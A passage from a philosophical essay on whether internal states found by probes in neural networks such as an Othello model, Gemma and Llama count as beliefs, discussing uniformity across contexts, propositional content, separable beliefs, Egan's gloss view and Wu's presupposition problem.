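Accuracy alone is not enough, since probes that do well on simple facts can fail on negated statements, as Herrmann and Levinstein found in earlier work. Adding coherence does not solve the problem, because properties other than truth, such as being true and easy to check online, also produce consistent verdicts. Use is difficult to test because a model's behavior depends on its goals as well as its beliefs. A liar, for instance, benefits from true beliefs as much as an honest person does.

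### Why context strains uniformity

A state that depends on context can be accurate, coherent and in use within one context, but uniformity concerns what happens across contexts. Suppose each state consists of two numbers, and true and false statements have these states:

| Subject | True | False |
|---|---|---|
| Cities | (2, 0) | (−2, 0) |
| Plants | (0, 2) | (0, −2) |
| Chakras | (−2, 0) | (2, 0) |

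A probe along (1, 0) works for cities but gives 0 for every statement about plants. A probe along (1, 1) works for both, giving 2 for true statements and −2 for false ones. But no single direction works for both cities and chakras, because any direction that ranks one correctly ranks the other backwards. Herrmann and Levinstein say that reversing the direction when the subject changes counts as using a different method to read the state. The factuality reversals in Gemma, where the probe ranked false answers about chakras above true ones, therefore directly violate uniformity.

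The example of cities and plants resembles what Ying and colleagues found in Llama 3.3 70B. After removing the directions that tracked truth in general, they could still find directions that separated true from false statements about one kind of subject, but these did little better than chance on other subjects. Shifting the model's internal states along the general directions did not improve its answers, so the directions that best meet uniformity may not best meet use.

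Uniformity also depends on which layer researchers probe. Poulis, Crovella and Terzi (2026), in *Testing the Limits of Truth Directions in LLMs*, trained probes on statements such as "The city of Paris is in France" at every layer of a 32-layer model. In layers 4 to 10, the probes almost always scored false negated statements as truer than true ones, but in the middle layers they ranked them correctly. The early states seem to partly reflect whether a sentence contains "not". The truth of sums became readable only in later layers.

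Herrmann and Levinstein allow that a method could be uniform without relying on a single direction at a single layer, as long as researchers knew where to look for each kind of statement. Context-dependence is therefore a problem for uniformity only to the extent that researchers cannot predict it. In the Othello network, for example, anyone who knows whose turn it is can translate "mine" and "yours" into black and white with a single rule.

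If Gemma's direction stands for what is correct in the model's current role, a similar rule would restore uniformity there. But a state that tracks what a role accepts is not obviously a belief of the model's. It could be a belief if each role were a separate believer. That seems strained for the scripted argument in which the probe's output swung back and forth as Gemma changed sides, since an actor who plays two characters does not change their own beliefs with every line. More plausibly, the state represents what the current role accepts without being anyone's belief.

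A model could in principle track both whether a statement is true and whether it was widely believed at a given time. Sturgeon and colleagues found that the direction for statements widely believed in a historical character's time was almost at right angles to their truth direction. They also warn that their truth probes may respond to how coherent or likely a statement is rather than to what the model believes.

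### Propositions and lists of concepts

Truth and falsity belong to propositions, so a state needs propositional content to be a belief. Chalmers (2025) argues in *Propositional Interpretability in Artificial Intelligence* that identifying a system's active concepts is not enough. The concepts "kill" and "humans" are active both in a system that represents "kill humans" and in one that represents "don't kill humans". Researchers would also need to know the system's attitude to the proposition, since believing that a war has begun is different from wanting one.

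Chalmers proposes that researchers build a "thought logging" system that lists a model's attitudes as they occur. For a chess program, the log might show the goal of winning, then a judgement with 80% confidence that moving the queen to f8 will win, then the goal of making that move.

Sparse autoencoders cannot produce such a log on their own. In the largest dictionary for Claude 3 Sonnet, about 100 features were active at a time. These give a list of concepts but do not show how the concepts fit together. A few features might stand for whole propositions, but there are too many possible propositions for each to have its own feature. Fodor and Pylyshyn raised the same difficulty about networks with one unit for each thought.

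In 2024 Jiahai Feng and colleagues found a partial solution. If a text says that Greg lives in Italy and Maria lives in Peru, one probe can find the names and another the countries, but together they yield only a list, without showing who lives where. Feng and colleagues found that the states for concepts that belong together share values in a small part of the activation space. If those values are (1, 0) for Greg and Italy, and (0, 1) for Maria and Peru, then multiplying them entry by entry and adding the results gives 1 for Greg and Italy but 0 for Greg and Peru. A further probe can use this to recover the proposition that Greg lives in Italy.

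In this simplified example, the value (1, 0) has no lasting meaning. In another text it might connect a different name with a different country. But the rule that matching values belong together stays the same, so context-dependent states may be part of how a network represents propositions at all. This supports the weakened sense, which allows content to vary with context as long as the variation is regular.

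The method works only for types of concept that the researchers chose in advance, and it recovers the content of a text, which may differ from what the model believes. The natural language autoencoders that Anthropic now uses are more flexible because they describe a state in sentences and can attribute beliefs. However, the model that writes the description might combine concepts that the original state contained only as a list. Researchers could check this by swapping who did what in the input and seeing whether the description changes to match.

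Chalmers also suggests that researchers could study attitudes more general than beliefs and desires in AI systems, and leave open whether any of them are mental. A thermostat, for example, plausibly represents that the temperature is 60 degrees and has the goal of 70, although it may have no beliefs or desires in the ordinary sense. The weakened sense fits this approach well, provided that the states have propositional contents.

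### Whether a network has separate beliefs

William Ramsey, Stephen Stich and Joseph Garon argued in *Connectionism, Eliminativism and the Future of Folk Psychology* (1990) that everyday psychology treats beliefs as separate items, which people can gain or lose one at a time and which can cause actions independently of one another. In their example, Alice wants to send emails and to talk to her research assistant, and she believes she can do both at her office. Everyday psychology allows that only one of these reasons may have made her go there.

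Ramsey, Stich and Garon trained a small network to classify 16 propositions, such as "dogs have fur", as true or false. They then trained a second network on the same propositions and one more. Both networks classified "dogs have fur" as true, but their weights were very different. No part of either network stored that proposition alone, since the same weights contributed to many answers. So it seemed to make no sense to ask which stored proposition had caused a particular answer. Ramsey and his colleagues concluded that if human memory works in this way, people do not have beliefs as everyday psychology conceives of them.

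Andy Clark and others replied that separate causes can exist at the level of activation patterns, even if the weights overlap. In Othello, for example, a move might be legal because it traps one disc in a row, or because it traps another along a diagonal. Researchers can change one of these discs in the Othello network's internal state, leave the other alone and see whether the network still predicts the move. When Nanda and colleagues changed discs in this way, the predictions closely matched the altered boards, so the states for different squares seem to act fairly independently.

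Ramsey, Stich and Garon anticipated this reply. An activation pattern lasts only while the network processes an input, but a belief can last for years. Only the tendency of the network's weights to produce the pattern lasts, and those weights also do many other things.

More recent work suggests that stored facts are partly separable. Chalmers describes how Kevin Meng and colleagues altered the weights in a middle layer of a language model so that its output placed the Eiffel Tower in Rome. The model then generated advice to fly to Rome for people who wanted to see the tower. But it did not complete "Rome has a tower called" with "the Eiffel Tower", as a person who had acquired the belief probably would, so the researchers seem to have changed something narrower than a belief.

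The weakened sense still applies even if Ramsey, Stich and Garon are right about the weights, because it concerns states that occur while a network is processing something. A lasting belief would require more than such states. If the belief that dogs have fur has a different vehicle in each context, then it must count as one belief because those vehicles share the same content and have similar effects, rather than because a single item is stored.

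### Content as a gloss

The philosopher Frances Egan argues that even human mental content depends on interpretation. In her view, a computational theory of the mind describes mechanisms by the mathematical functions they compute. She treats statements about what their states represent as an explanatory gloss, which connects the computation to the ability that scientists want to explain. For example, some cells in the visual system compute where the brightness of an image changes most sharply. In ordinary surroundings these places are often the edges of objects, so scientists say the cells represent edges. If sharp changes usually came from shadows, the cells would compute the same function, but scientists might say they represented shadows.

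On this view, the Othello network computes scores for moves, and the labels "mine" and "yours" help explain why it scores legal moves higher. The label "black" would lead to bad predictions, so the choice of gloss is not arbitrary. Content variation would mean that different glosses are most helpful in different contexts. If Egan is right, the weakened sense is therefore quite defensible, but dependence on an interpreter no longer distinguishes a network's representations from a person's.

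### How representation begins

Wu (2026), in *The Presupposition Problem in Representation Genesis*, argues that Egan's view still leaves open what makes a system suitable for such a gloss. Wu's wider question is how a system that represents nothing first comes to represent something. The main theories, in Wu's view, answer it only by assuming a system that already represents:

- The language of thought theory starts from a mind that already has meaningful symbols. Fodor himself argued that people cannot learn their basic concepts by testing hypotheses, because they would need those concepts to form the hypotheses.
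- Theories based on function appeal to the selection of states that guide behaviour. But a system that uses a state as a guide to the world seems to be representing already.
- Predictive processing explains perception through the brain's expectations about the world, and those expectations already have content.

If theorists explain the assumed representations in the same way, the problem returns. Wu compares this to using genetic copying to explain the first thing that copied itself.

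The argument concerns a demanding kind of representation, in which a state must stand for something, later processing must respond to what it stands for, and a mismatch must count as a failure because of how the system itself is organised, not just because an observer judges it to be one. Wu allows that states without these features may represent in weaker senses. Wu illustrates the argument with language models, citing studies from 2023 and 2024 in which they reasoned poorly when statistical cues did not match the logic of a problem. Those results are weak evidence about current models, but the argument does not depend on them.

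The objection to theories of function is not convincing against the weakened sense. Before training, the Othello network's states did not guide it to legal moves. Training strengthened whatever reduced its errors, and later layers came to rely on states that tracked the board. None of this required the network to have already used a state as a representation. Wu would reply that this describes a physical change without explaining why the resulting states count as representations. But they count because they meet the three conditions of the weakened sense, with training setting the standard for error. This definition is not circular, though some may find it too weak.

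Wu's requirement that failure must count as failure for the system itself is harder to meet. Each error changed the Othello network's weights during training, but after training an illegal move changes nothing, and only the researchers treat it as a mistake. A language model that detects and corrects a contradiction in its own answer comes closer to meeting the requirement, particularly if researchers can show that the correction depends on the state that was wrong.
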